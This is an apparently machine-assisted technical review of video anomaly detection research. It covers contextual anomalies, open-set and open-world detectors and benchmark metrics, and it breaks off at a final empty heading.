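Under a threat definition, some of the fall in AUC is not a fault. A system that looks for robberies and explosions should give a low score to a dog on the sidewalk or a person on a bench. If it ignored everything in Street Scene except real danger, its AUC on these labels would be close to 0.5. VADTree's 0.49 is what we would expect if its scores were unrelated to the labels, either because it failed to detect the events or because it correctly scored them as harmless.

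### Does a better prompt close the gap?

QVAD provides some evidence that pretrained models can do better on a single scene. Bekit and colleagues report an AUC of 0.843 on UCF-Crime and 0.680 on ComplexVAD, without training on video from either. VADTree reached only 0.542 on ComplexVAD. QVAD was not far behind two detectors with training suited to that collection, which reached 0.710 and 0.725.

But the comparison with VADTree is uneven. QVAD had instructions written for ComplexVAD, while Bekit and colleagues guided VADTree with assumptions specific to UBnormal. They also tuned the smoothing of QVAD's scores separately for each collection. QVAD's advantage may therefore come partly from instructions that reflected what the people who labelled ComplexVAD were looking for.

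The written definition was not enough by itself. With the ComplexVAD instructions, QVAD had an AUC of 0.498 with no follow-up questions, 0.497 with one, and 0.680 with two. The first description of a clip apparently left out the details that the definition referred to. On UCF-Crime, the first question did help, raising the AUC from 0.772 to 0.822, and a second raised it to 0.843.

So poor results on a single scene don't show that pretrained models can't find what is unusual there. The models may need a definition that matches the labels and a way to look for the relevant details. Yilmaz co-wrote both papers, which report results on opposite sides of this question.

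### Has anomaly detection become action recognition?

Mumcu and colleagues see their results as part of a wider change in the field. They examined 46 papers on video anomaly detection from five major computer vision and machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. All 46 presented methods meant mainly to work across many different scenes. Twenty used weakly supervised training, and 16 relied on the notion of normal behavior built into a language model. This second group grew from 5 of 21 papers in 2024 to 11 of 25 in 2025. Only five papers tested whether a detector could locate an anomaly within the frame, and none modelled how normal behavior varies from one part of a scene to another.

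Mumcu and colleagues argue that this work has turned anomaly detection into a form of action recognition, the task of identifying what people in a video are doing. The training data for large pretrained models includes many examples of fires, burglaries and fights. In their view, systems built on these models respond to those familiar categories rather than to departures from what is normal at a given place, so a boxing match could set off an alarm. They add that standard benchmarks use the same types of anomaly for training and testing, so the tests don't measure how a detector would handle a new type.

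The count clearly shows that single-scene work has become uncommon at these conferences. It is weaker evidence of a move towards action recognition, because a detector can cover many scenes and still learn only from normal video. ShanghaiTech, for example, has 13 camera views and labels bicycles and cars on a campus as anomalies. The count also leaves out workshops, where Contextual GMM was published.

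Ramachandra and Jones had made a similar point about UCF-Crime, describing its task as "more akin to activity detection" and excluding it from their comparison of single-scene collections. Liu and colleagues think that weakly supervised detection resembles ordinary binary classification, and note that it can find only the types of event that someone has specified.

In the early results, detecting anomalies was closer to learning a broad class of harmful events than to recognizing particular actions. Sultani and colleagues trained their detector with a single label that covered robbery, arson and road accidents alike, and it ranked anomalous frames fairly well without having to name a category. They also tested whether two action-recognition methods could name the category of each anomalous video, and the methods were right only 23.0% and 28.4% of the time. Modern vision-language models are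 much better at naming what a video shows.

Zhu, Chen and Sultani defend the use of crime categories. They argue that some anomalies that matter in practice are clearly defined and follow specific patterns, so it makes sense to train on examples of them. Liu and colleagues add that this definition is closer to how people think about anomalies, and they consider the results more reliable than those from training only on normal video. Even Mumcu and colleagues accept that general models are useful when it is enough to find common anomalies such as fights and falls, and that not having to retrain for every camera is an advantage.

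If a station manager wants to know about fights, a system that recognizes fights is enough, whether or not researchers call it anomaly detection. Mantini and colleagues point out at the start of their paper that if we knew which events required attention, the problem would reduce to detecting those events. The complaint about action recognition is stronger when the manager also wants to find dangers that nobody has listed.

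Sultani and colleagues recognized that it is difficult to list every possible anomaly. They criticized detectors built for one kind of event, such as violence or traffic accidents, because these could not find anything else. They then tested their own detector on 13 categories of anomaly. This list is much broader than a single category, and it is a better definition for detecting the thief on platform 2 than anything in Street Scene. To detect the passenger on the track, the manager would have to add a fourteenth category or use a detector that responds to unusual events.

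## How does context change what counts as anomalous?

Whether an event is unusual often depends on where and when it happens. Passengers run along platform 2 every morning as the train doors close, but hardly anyone runs there when no train is due. A contextual anomaly is an event that is improbable for its place, time or circumstances, though it may be common overall. Ruff and colleagues define it by replacing the density p⁺(x) with a conditional density p⁺(x|t), where t is the context. The set of anomalies then depends on t:

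A(t) = {x : p⁺(x|t) ≤ τ}.

In their example, a mean daily temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica.

A detector that ignores context uses an average of the conditional densities, weighted by how often each context occurs. *Out of Context* (Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this average can hide some anomalies and produce false ones. Suppose that 8% of the people on platform 2 run in the last minute before a departure, and 0.1% run at other times. If a tenth of all observations come from those last minutes, runners make up 0.89% overall. A detector that flags anything below 0.5% would then ignore someone running when no train is due. It would also flag engineers walking on the track on a maintenance night, because they are a tiny share of the year's observations, even though they may be most of the people on camera that night.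 With the conditional density, the same threshold would flag the runner and ignore the engineers.

A detector has to use information about which context applies. A more powerful model of the average across contexts would not remove this need, because many different sets of conditional densities have the same average. Comparing an event with every context and keeping the best match would also fail, because someone running at a quiet time would match the minute before a departure, when running is normal.

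### Context and location

Mumcu and colleagues use "context" more narrowly, to mean the kind of surroundings, and distinguish it from location, a particular spot in the camera's view. A model of context in this sense could learn that cars belong on roads and not on sidewalks. But people might regularly cross one patch of grass and never walk on another in the same scene, in which case only location distinguishes a normal walk from an anomalous one.

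Two pictures of a boxing match illustrate the problem. In one, the fight is in the ring, which is normal. In the other, a fight has broken out in the audience. A detector that responds to fighting wherever it happens will treat the two alike.

Unlike a rule about roads and sidewalks, a rule about one patch of grass cannot apply to many cameras. Ramachandra and colleagues point out that positions in one scene do not correspond to positions in another, so a single model of many scenes cannot learn rules about specific locations. Such a model also requires the same behavior to be normal in every scene. A truck backing up to a building is normal at a loading dock but may be anomalous elsewhere.

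Even a detector trained on one camera can fail to learn location. Yang and Radke demonstrated this with simple shapes in their 2025 paper *Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions*. Their training images had red squares only in the upper left quarter and blue circles only in the lower half. An autoencoder trained to rebuild these images rebuilt images with misplaced shapes just as well, so its error didn't distinguish them from normal images. The autoencoder was a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns at every position, and it had learned the shapes' appearance without their locations.

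### Learning the regions of a street

Yang and Radke's own method is the one listed as Contextual GMM in the earlier comparison on Street Scene. It learns location rules from normal video of one scene:

1. Software finds the objects in each frame and tracks them over a few frames.
2. It describes each object with six numbers. Four mark it as a person, bicycle, car or motorcycle, and two give its main direction and speed.
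3. For every pixel, it records which kinds of object passed over it, in which directions and how fast.
4. It groups pixels with similar records into regions, using a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. On Street Scene, the regions roughly match the traffic lanes, bicycle lanes and sidewalks, although nobody has drawn them.
5. It fits another mixture model to the objects seen in each region. This is an estimate of p⁺(x|t), with the region as t.
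6. In new video, it assigns each object to a region by its position. The object's score is −log p⁺(x|t), and the frame takes the highest score of any object in it.

Yang and Radke tried between 2 and 16 regions and chose 12, the number at which normal objects from one region were least probable under the other regions' models. In one test video, a person gets out of a parked car, steps into the bicycle lane and crosses the road. The anomaly score stays low in the parking area and the bicycle lane, then jumps when the person enters the traffic lanes.

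The table compares this method with others on Street Scene. Besides the AUC for whole frames, it gives two measures that require a detector to locate the anomaly within the frame. RBDC is based on the share of anomalous regions found, and TBDC on the share of anomalous tracks found, at false-alarm rates from zero to one per frame. For these two measures, 0.5 is not chance level. EVAL (Singh, Jones and Learned-Miller, 2023) compares each piece of video with stored examples from the same place, and T-EVAL is its successor.

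| Method | Areas with their own model | RBDC | TBDC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL | 900 | 0.243 | 0.645 | Not reported |
| T-EVAL | No fixed areas | 0.309 | 0.729 | 0.660 |
| Yang and Radke, square grid | 144 | 0.259 | 0.561 | 0.702 |
| Yang and Radke, learned regions | 12 | 0.340 | 0.625 | 0.670 |
| T-EVAL with MLLM-EVAD | No fixed areas | 0.311 | 0.735 | 0.668 |

The 12 learned regions gave the best RBDC, but the plain grid had a higher AUC. A version that used only two of the three attributes (type of object, direction and speed) had an even higher AUC, 0.731. Learning the regions therefore helped to locate anomalies, but the results do not show that it helps to identify the frames that contain them.

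Another test by Yang and Radke supports the distinction between surroundings and location. They replaced their regions with a map from SegFormer, a network that labels the parts of an image by what they look like. RBDC fell to 0.205, or to 0.291 when they grouped the network's output into the same number of regions as their own map. Two lanes of traffic can look identical while cars travel along them in opposite directions, and a map based on appearance gives both lanes the same label.

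Language models have not yet removed the need for location information. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents MLLM-EVAD, which uses a model to write a sentence about each object or pair of nearby objects, then compares it with sentences from normal video of the same scene. The sentences alone lacked details such as direction and speed, so for Street Scene the researchers combined them with T-EVAL, which stores each object's position and path. Adding the sentences to T-EVAL raised the AUC by only 0.008. They helped more on ComplexVAD, where the method detected anomalies such as a person filming with a phone while someone else pushed them along in a large box.

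Researchers also have few datasets on which to test such methods. *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (2026) describes NWPU Campus, which covers 43 scenes, as the first to explicitly include scene-dependent anomalies. But a good result on NWPU Campus may not show how well a method handles context. *Beyond Isolated Entities* (2026), for example, uses a hand-picked subset with anomalies such as fighting and stealing, which do not depend on the scene.

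### Time and circumstances

Ramachandra and colleagues give the example of people entering a cinema at dawn, and suggest using a different model for each time of day. Yang and Radke (2024), in *Context-aware Video Anomaly Detection in Long-Term Datasets*, consider this too simple for a place like a baseball stadium, which is busy at 11:30 a.m. on some game days and quiet at that time on other days. They collected 2,000 one-minute videos of a stadium over three months, along with the hour, day of the week and game schedule. They trained a network to match videos with their contexts, so that a poor match produces a high anomaly score.

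One test of a context-aware detector used 20 normal videos, each scored twice, once with its true context and once with a false one. For example, a video of a crowd arriving for a game might carry a label saying that the game had started two hours earlier. The detector's AUC was 0.920. A detector that ignores context must get 0.5 on this test, because it gives both copies the same score. The advantage was much smaller on 12 videos with real anomalies, many of which would have been unusual at any time. The AUC there was 0.755, against 0.723 for the best of three older detectors.

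Some context does not appear in the video or in a timetable. Wilkinghoff and colleagues imagine a person in a museum gallery at night, who may be a guard on patrol or an intruder. The system has to infer who the person is and whether they have permission to be there. The camera on platform 2 cannot identify most people, so the system would often have to guess.

### When each context has too little data

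Every additional context divides the training data further. Suppose a developer has a million observations of a station and splits them between 50 zones and the 168 hours of the week. This makes 8,400 cells, with about 119 observations in each. An act seen once in 500 observations will occur an average of 0.24 times per cell. If it is spread evenly, the chance that a given cell has no example is

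(1 − 1/500)¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.79.

The camera has recorded this harmless act 2,000 times, yet about 79% of the cells contain no example of it. A detector that flags whatever is new to a cell will raise nearly 1,600 false alerts over the next 2,000 occurrences. In a cell with one example, the act makes up 0.84% of the 119 observations, four times its true share.

The developer would need about 12.6 million observations to reduce the share of cells without an example to 5%. Merging cells requires less data. With 12 regions and four equally busy periods of the week, each cell would contain about 42 examples of the act. But the detector would then treat all the hours within a period alike, so it might not distinguish three in the morning from eleven at night.

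When Yang and Radke divided the Street Scene picture into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, many squares contained no objects in the training video, so they could not train a model there. They used larger squares for their grid. The learned regions solve the same problem by pooling places where similar things happen.

Another remedy is to rely on context only where there is enough data. Liang and Parthasarathy (2016), in *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection*, predict the expected behavior in two ways, from the average of observations in similar contexts and from a model fitted to all the data. They combine the two predictions, giving the local average a weight of

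λ = √(n / n_max),

where n is the number of observations in similar contexts and n_max is the largest such number for any observation. If n is 119 and n_max is 10,000, the local average gets a weight of about 11%. If n is zero, the prediction comes entirely from the general model.

*Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026), a paper on ship movements, objects that falling back on a general model reduces the influence of context in exactly the rare conditions where it needs careful handling. Its own method gives context more influence when the context is rare. The choice between these approaches is difficult for a station camera at three in the morning. The camera has recorded few people at that hour, so estimates of what is normal then are poor. But a general model would compare a person walking along the platform with the daytime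 crowd and would not flag them.

Wilkinghoff and colleagues respond to the complaint about data by arguing that detectors without context have the same problem. If the training video never showed a maintenance night, a detector will flag the engineers whether or not it uses context. The researchers recommend models that infer the context and apply what they learn in one context to others, instead of a separate model for each. This should reduce the amount of data needed, but only if the model correctly identifies similar contexts.

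### Which alerts context can remove

In the earlier example of a million station visits, 50 of the rarity detector's 100 alerts were for wheelchair users reversing on a ramp. If the ramp accounts for only 500 of those visits, one in ten people there is reversing in a wheelchair, and a detector that conditions on location will not flag them. That leaves 50 alerts, including all 28 harmful fights, so the share of correct alerts doubles from 28% to 56%.

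The detector still misses all 150 thefts, and conditioning on context may make them harder to find. Close contact is more common beside the doors of a full train than in the station as a whole, so p⁺(x|t) is higher there than p⁺(x). Context would help detect a thief who stood close to someone on an almost empty platform, but pickpockets have good reason to work in crowds.

Conditioning on time and place also does little to keep a detector from flagging the man walking backwards with his camera, because few people do that at any hour or anywhere on the platform. Yang and Radke's examples of successful detections on Street Scene include a dog on the sidewalk and a parking attendant writing a ticket. Both match the labels, but a security guard would probably consider them false alarms.

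### Harm that is routine in one place

The formula for the probability of harm can be written for a single context:

P(harm | x, t) = π(t) q(x|t) / p(x|t).

Each term now covers only the events in context t, and a contextual detector estimates only p(x|t). The share of harmful events, π(t), can differ from place to place. Suppose one event in 1,000 is harmful at the platform edge and one in 100,000 in the ticket hall. If an event in each place has the same p(x|t) and q(x|t), the one at the platform edge is 100 times as likely to be harmful, but the detector gives both the same score.

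A detector also learns to treat harmful behavior as normal if it is routine in a place. In a 2024 paper, Yang and Radke changed what counted as normal by adding just three videos of cyclists, labelled "Biker Day", to the training data of a UCSD collection in which cyclists are anomalies. The same cyclist in another video then received a low anomaly score with that label and a high one without it. The training procedure would work the same way if the added behavior were dangerous. At a small station where passengers often cross the rails on foot, a detector would learn that people on the track are normal.

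A single example may sometimes be enough to make a behavior count as normal. Singh and colleagues define an anomaly as something significantly different from all the normal video of the same place. Their method, EVAL, discards near-duplicates from its stored examples, so it does not record how often each thing happened. One dangerous crossing in the training video could therefore make later crossings look normal.

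Speeding is dangerous but often routine, and how common it is depends on the road and the hour. According to *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, compared with 9% on single carriageways with the national speed limit. Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT* reports that the figure for 30 mph roads was 70% at five in the morning. The same article quotes a road-safety charity's policy director, who attributes more than 300 deaths in 2023 to excessive speed. A detector that learned what was normal on a 30 mph road at that hour would treat moderate speeding as typical, though it could still flag a car at 90 mph. It might also give a higher anomaly score to a driver who kept well below the limit.

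Wilkinghoff and colleagues accept that some anomalies do not depend on context, because they violate a physical limit or a safety condition wherever they occur. They add that a model designed for contextual anomalies may miss these. A speed camera checks one such condition without estimating how common each speed is. It compares each car's speed with the road's limit, which stays the same however many drivers exceed it.

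## Can a detector cope with new kinds of event or a changed definition?

A detector can become out of date in two ways. Something may happen that no training video showed, such as a ceiling panel coming loose above platform 2. Or the station manager may change which events count as anomalies, for example by banning smoking. Open-set detection addresses the first problem by detecting kinds of anomaly that were absent from training, but it keeps the definition of an anomaly fixed. Open-world detection addresses the second by letting the user change the definition while the detector is in use.

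Researchers do not use the term "open-world" consistently. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) defines open-world recognition as keeping track of examples from unknown classes and extending the classifier to cover them. This adds to the classes the system can recognize without changing what it is meant to look for.

### Leaving room for the unknown

Open-set detection comes from open-set recognition, a problem in classification. An ordinary classifier assigns everything to one of the classes it learned, so a classifier for cats and dogs will call a horse one or the other. According to *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018), researchers discussed the problem in face recognition before Scheirer and colleagues stated it formally. They called the region far from all training examples "open space". *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) adapts their measure of the danger,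 the open space risk:

open space risk = volume of open space assigned to known classes ÷ total volume assigned to known classes.

Suppose a classifier is trained on walkers at 0.5 to 2 m/s and runners at 3 to 6 m/s, and the camera can measure speeds up to 30 m/s. If the classifier labels everything above 2.5 m/s a runner, it will label a motorcycle a runner too. It assigns the whole 30 m/s range to known classes, but 25.5 m/s lies outside the training examples, so the open space risk is 0.85. If it instead labels every speed outside the two training ranges "unknown", the risk falls to zero, but it then rejects a runner at 6.1 m/s. Developers have to balance these two kinds of error. Volume, like density, depends on the choice of features.

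Open-set recognition allows the answer "unknown", but a video detector has to classify events as "anomalous" or "normal". Zhu, Bao and Yu (2022) explain in *Towards Open Set Video Anomaly Detection* that their detector only has to separate anomalies from normal events, not determine whether an anomaly is of a familiar kind. Someone must therefore decide in advance which unfamiliar events are anomalies.

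### New anomalies in an animated world

Acsintoae, Florescu and colleagues (2021) built *UBnormal*, a dataset for testing detectors on new kinds of anomaly. They placed animated people and vehicles in front of photographs of 29 real places, partly because hurting people to get real footage would be unethical. Walking, standing, sitting, yelling and three other activities count as normal in every scene. The 22 kinds of anomaly include harmful and harmless events, and those in the test videos never appear in the training videos.

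| Videos | Harmful events or signs of harm | Other anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Falling, walking injured, running injured | Dancing, crawling, stumbling |
| Validation | Fighting, stealing | Sleeping, turning in a full circle |
| Test | Seizure, car crash, accident between a car and people, fire, smoke | Running, jumping, lying down, shuffling, walking drunk, jaywalking, driving outside the lane |

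Acsintoae and colleagues do not separate the two columns, so a detector gets the same credit for detecting someone jumping as for detecting someone having a seizure.

A detector trained only on normal video had a pooled AUC of 0.593 on the test videos. Adding the training anomalies raised it to 0.613, so examples of falling and dancing helped a little with kinds of event that were not in its training data. TimeSformer, an action-recognition network that Acsintoae and colleagues trained to tell normal from abnormal, reached 0.685. But when they calculated an AUC for each video and averaged the results, the detector with added anomalies scored higher, with 0.856 to TimeSformer's 0.803. The per-video average is probably more relevant to an operator with one camera.

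Novelty is a more useful sign of an anomaly in this test than it would be at a station, because the test videos contain new anomalies but no new normal activities. As with the simulated network traffic, a detector could treat everything unfamiliar as an anomaly and never be wrong.

### Learning from some harms to detect others

Zhu, Bao and Yu tested unfamiliar harms in real videos. They removed some kinds of crime and accident from the training part of UCF-Crime and tested on all 13. Their detector combines weakly supervised training with a model of normal behavior:

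1. A pretrained network turns each clip of 16 frames into features. Two more networks adjust the features using clips that are close in time or similar in content.
2. A classifier estimates two amounts of evidence for each clip, α₊ for an anomaly and α₋ for a normal event. The anomaly score is α₊/(α₊ + α₋), and the uncertainty is 2/(α₊ + α₋).
3. From the anomalous videos, the training procedure keeps only clips with a high score and plenty of evidence, because many clips in those videos are normal.
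4. A density model learns the distribution of normal clips. The procedure draws artificial clips from this model and keeps those with low density as pseudo-anomalies.
5. The classifier trains again on the normal clips, the selected anomalous clips and the pseudo-anomalies.

The second step distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. If both amounts are 50, the score is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.02. If both are 1, the lowest possible value, the score is still 0.5 but the uncertainty is 1. The detector uses this difference to select training clips, but its final output is only the score, so an operator could not tell an ambiguous event from one unlike anything in training.

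The fourth step relies on a guess that new anomalies will lie where normal clips are sparse. A developer makes a similar guess when choosing a reference distribution for artificial anomalies. Zhu and colleagues accept that a density model cannot detect anomalies that closely resemble normal events, and they use the model only to produce training examples.

The detector reached an AUC of 0.767 on UCF-Crime when its training data included only one kind of crime or accident, and 0.801 when it included nine. Detectors trained only on normal video reached at most 0.705 in the comparison. Zhu and colleagues were surprised that weakly supervised detectors did so well with few kinds of anomaly, and suggested that events such as abuse, assault and vandalism have a lot in common.

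This explanation fits another of their results. On XD-Violence, with one kind of anomaly in training, using pseudo-anomalies instead of random noise in a simplified version of the detector raised the AUC only from 0.668 to 0.671. The detector's ability to recognize unfamiliar harms probably came mostly from familiar ones, and only slightly from the assumption that anomalies are rare. On platform 2, examples of fights might therefore help it detect a stabbing, but would be less likely to help it detect a loose ceiling panel.

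### Is a new event dangerous?

A brass band might play on platform 2 for the first time, or a gas cylinder might leak there. Both events would be new to the detector, but an operator would want very different responses to them.

The formula from the station example, P(harm | x) = π q(x)/p(x), shows why novelty cannot separate harmful new events from harmless ones. If a kind of event has never occurred in the recordings, the estimated density of all events, p(x), and that of harmful events, q(x), are both close to zero there. Suppose the new kind makes up one event in a million. The recordings are equally consistent with none of these events being harmful, as with the band, which would make the probability of harm 0, and with all of them being harmful, which would make it 1.

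To choose between them, a detector needs knowledge from elsewhere. It may recognize that an event resembles a known harm, as Zhu and colleagues' detector apparently did. But a harmless event can also resemble one, as the crowd at the relay race did for Sultani and colleagues' detector.

### When the user changes the definition

Open-set detection assumes that the system has seen only some kinds of anomaly, but that the full set is fixed. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Video Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, object that users change what counts as an anomaly. A hospital may want to know about people without masks during a flu outbreak but not at other times. A pedestrian on a road is normal in a collection of crime videos, but would usually be an anomaly on a freeway. An open-set method has no way to learn that something it used to flag is now acceptable.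 Methods that detect and name new kinds of event from text labels have the same limitation if they assume a fixed set of anomalies.

Liu and colleagues express this with three variables: the video V, the definition Z and the label Y. They assume that a video and a definition together determine the label, so that y = F(v, z) for some function F. If a detector receives only the video, the probability of a label is

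P(Y = y | V = v) = the sum of P(Z = z | V = v) over every definition z for which F(v, z) = y.

Suppose a video v shows a hospital visitor without a mask, and a mask rule was in force for a quarter of such videos in training. The probability that the visitor is anomalous is then 0.25. During an outbreak the rule is always in force, so the probability rises to 1 even though the video is the same. This change is called concept drift. A detector that also receives the definition Z avoids it, because P(Y | V, Z) stays fixed at 1 when the rule is in force and 0 when it is not.

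A rule can also change before people's behavior does. On the first morning of a hospital's mask rule, most visitors may still arrive without a mask, and a rarity detector would give higher anomaly scores to the few who wear one. Adding the date as context would not help until enough visitors had changed their habits, but the hospital wants the new definition to apply at once.

The result about P(Y | V, Z) follows immediately from the assumption that V and Z determine Y, so the question is whether that assumption holds. Liu and colleagues consider two possible counterexamples, a corridor that is off limits only during examinations and a place where the video does not show whether people may smoke. They say the user can add the examination timetable or the smoking rule to the definition.

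This works for rules because the user knows them, but it does not work for every threat. Two videos of a bag on a bench can be identical even if only one of the bags contains a bomb. If the definition is "a bag that contains a bomb", the videos need different labels, and the user cannot add what each bag contains to the definition without already knowing it. In such cases even a perfect detector can only estimate the probability of harm.

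### A detector that reads the definition

Liu and colleagues built LaGoVAD, a detector that takes a written definition of an anomaly along with the video. Separate networks turn the frames and the text into features, a third network combines them, and the detector scores each moment of the video. To train it, they assembled PreVAD, a collection of 35,279 videos, of which 11,979 show anomalies such as violence, fires and traffic accidents. Each anomalous video has a category and a description written by a vision-language model.

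Liu and colleagues then designed Drift@5, a test that changes the definition of an anomaly. It uses five definitions, each of which treats only some of a collection's categories as anomalies. Under one definition for XD-Violence, fighting, shooting and riots are anomalies, while abuse, car accidents and explosions are normal. The test result is the average of the results under the five definitions.

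LaGoVAD had an average AUC of 0.857 on XD-Violence and 0.856 on MSAD. VadCLIP, an older detector that Liu and colleagues retrained on the same videos, had 0.813 and 0.852. In a video of someone knocking over a trashcan, LaGoVAD's anomaly score rose when the definition included this act and stayed low when it did not. With a contradictory definition, however, the scores became unstable, and the detector cannot ask the user what they meant.

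### Which definitions change in practice?

Several of the same researchers later criticized Drift@5. In *ESOM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that treating explosions as normal is unnatural. They argue that the events that sometimes count as normal and sometimes as anomalous in practice are more often minor violations, such as smoking or jaywalking.

OpenDef-Bench has 770 surveillance videos and 1,492 samples, each of which pairs a video with a definition and the correct answer. Annotators first marked every event that someone might consider abnormal. They then wrote definitions that suited the place and recorded whether each event matched them. A pet in a meeting room is an anomaly under one definition and normal under another. Each definition lists several kinds of event, some of them similar, such as "riding a bicycle with one hand" and "cycling with a passenger".

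All the detectors did much worse on these definitions than on Drift@5. The table also gives their results on ShanghaiTech, which has a fixed definition. The footage is similar because some of OpenDef-Bench's videos come from ShanghaiTech.

| Detector | AUC on XD-Violence with Drift@5 | AUC on OpenDef-Bench | AUC on ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 0.857 | 0.482 | 0.457 |
| LAVAD | 0.817 | 0.501 | 0.576 |
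| Qwen3-VL-8B, given the whole video | 0.788 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| ESOM | 0.893 | 0.592 | 0.771 |

LaGoVAD does no better than chance on either OpenDef-Bench or ShanghaiTech, so we cannot attribute all of its drop in performance to the changing definitions. It may have trouble with plain surveillance footage or minor events. ESOM, the newer system by Liu and colleagues, gives clearer evidence that changing definitions are difficult, because it did well on ShanghaiTech but reached only 0.592 on OpenDef-Bench.

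Before ESOM looks at any video, a language model rewrites the user's definition as a table. For each kind of event, the table describes what counts, what looks similar but does not count, and when the event starts and ends. In a stripped-down version of ESOM, this table raised the share of samples with the correct category from 27.4% to 31.9%. The AUC, which reflects how well the model finds when events occur, hardly changed (0.527 to 0.524).

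### Do people agree about severe harms?

If Liu and colleagues are right about what varies, a station manager may not need to define every anomaly from scratch. Nearly every site would want to know about an explosion, a stabbing or a person on the rails, but sites would differ over whether to flag smoking, dogs and bicycles. A detector could then combine a fixed list of severe harms with rules that each site writes for itself.

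The evidence for this is limited. Liu and colleagues built OpenDef-Bench on their own judgment that treating explosions as normal was unnatural. They did not survey station managers or compare the definitions that different sites had chosen, so the benchmark reflects their view of what varies between sites and cannot confirm it.

Drift@5 also has a reasonable defence. A user may leave explosions out of a definition without thinking they are normal or harmless. For example, a guard who deals with fights may want the system to report only fights because a separate alarm covers fires. Liu and colleagues mentioned in their earlier paper that some users narrow a definition to remove events that don't interest them.

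People can also agree on a word but disagree about which cases it covers. Most people would include "assault" in a list of severe harms, but they might disagree about whether a rough arrest or a shove between friends counts. Even people who agree on every case may disagree about how severe each one is.

### Detectors that ignore the definition

Giving a detector a definition does not guarantee that it makes any difference. Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, use the term "definition blindness" for detectors whose scores do not follow the definition. In the clearest case, the score is

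S(V, z) = a(V) for every definition z,

where a(V) depends only on the video. If a video shows a shooting and later an explosion, such a detector gives both events the same high scores whether the user asks about shootings or explosions.

Song and Lee used LaGoVAD to check whether Drift@5, a test of changing definitions, would expose a detector that ignores the definition. LaGoVAD calculates one score from the video alone and another from the video combined with the definition, then merges the two. Song and Lee kept only the first score, which cannot change with the definition. This version still did almost as well as the full model, with a Drift@5 AUC of 0.847 against 0.859 on XD-Violence and 0.847 against 0.852 on MSAD.

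The reason is that most of the comparisons in Drift@5 have nothing to do with the choice of definition. Suppose the definition names fights. The AUC compares each frame of a fight with normal frames and with frames of other anomalies, such as explosions. If ω (omega) is the share of these comparison frames that are normal, then

overall AUC = ω × (AUC against normal frames) + (1 − ω) × (AUC against other anomalies).

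This is exact for any one definition, because the AUC is an average over pairs of frames. On UCF-Crime, to which Song and Lee extended the test, normal frames make up 96.4% of the comparison frames. LaGoVAD had an AUC of 0.808 against normal frames and 0.499 against other anomalies. The formula gives

0.964 × 0.808 + 0.036 × 0.499 ≈ 0.797,

which matches the reported result. (The inputs are averages over five definitions, so the match need not be perfect.) An overall AUC of 0.797 looks respectable, but 0.499 means that LaGoVAD could not tell the anomalies that the user had asked for from the others.

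The second part has little effect on LaGoVAD's overall AUC. We calculate that the AUC would have risen only to 0.815 if the model had separated the requested anomalies from the others perfectly, and would have been 0.779 if it had ranked every one of them the wrong way round, a difference of less than 0.04.

### Measuring whether a detector follows instructions

Song and Lee propose three measures that remove or cancel the comparison with normal frames:

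- DC-Disc is the AUC for telling the requested anomaly from other anomalies. Normal frames do not enter into it.
- ΔDC-Det compares the requested anomaly with normal frames twice, first with the matching definition and then with definitions of other events. The measure is the difference between the two AUCs.
- ΔDC-Sel does the same for videos that contain two or more anomalies, but compares the requested anomaly with the others in that video.

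A detector that completely ignores the definition scores zero on both differences, however well it finds anomalies in general. A detector whose scores change at random with the wording should not do well either, because the matching definition has to raise the right event's score.

The table gives results on UCF-Crime. For ΔDC-Sel, Song and Lee joined clips of different anomalies together.

| Model | DC-Disc | ΔDC-Det | ΔDC-Sel |
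|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 0.452 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| VadCLIP | 0.520 | 0.032 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.613 | 0.117 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.649 | 0.145 | 0.267 |
| DeCoS | 0.761 | 0.300 | 0.391 |

LaGoVAD, the detector designed to follow definitions, hardly responded to them. The test may be somewhat unfair to it, because Song and Lee gave it one kind of anomaly at a time, whereas it was trained with several at once. But asking for a single kind of event is an ordinary request. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, two general vision-language models, followed the definitions better without special training.

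DeCoS is Song and Lee's own method. It starts with LaGoVAD's blind score, then compares the video with several definitions at once. Suppose that, measured relative to a description of normal activity, a clip's similarity is 0.10 to the definition of theft, 0.04 to falling and 0.01 to fire. DeCoS subtracts the average, 0.05, from each to get 0.05, −0.01 and −0.04, then adds a learned correction and multiplies the result by the blind score. The subtraction removes anything that makes a clip resemble all the anomalies equally. If the user supplies only one definition, DeCoS compares it with a description of normal video, and its DC-Disc on UCF-Crime is 0.693.

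Song and Lee also replaced event names with descriptions, such as "someone breaking into a building to take valuables". DeCoS still had a DC-Disc of 0.720 on UCF-Crime, so it does not depend entirely on familiar names.

The results changed more when Song and Lee used 43 XD-Violence videos in which several anomalies occurred naturally. DeCoS had a ΔDC-Sel of 0.361 and VadCLIP 0.192, while the general models, which had done well on the joined clips, fell to about zero or below. The joined clips came from different videos and so also differed in setting, which may have made them easier to tell apart. With only 43 videos, the figures are rough, and the DeCoS result varied considerably between training runs.

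All these tests use events from existing collections of crimes, accidents and other hazards, and Song and Lee caution that they do not show how well a detector would follow arbitrary definitions. DeCoS may have particular difficulty with the mask example because it multiplies its comparison of definitions by a blind score, which LaGoVAD learned from violence and accidents. If that score is close to zero for a visitor without a mask, the final score will be too, even when the user's definition describes that visitor. DeCoS is good at choosing among events that a fixed detector already scores as anomalous, but the hospital needs it to flag one that the fixed detector scores as normal.

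### Describing a hazard from beginning to end

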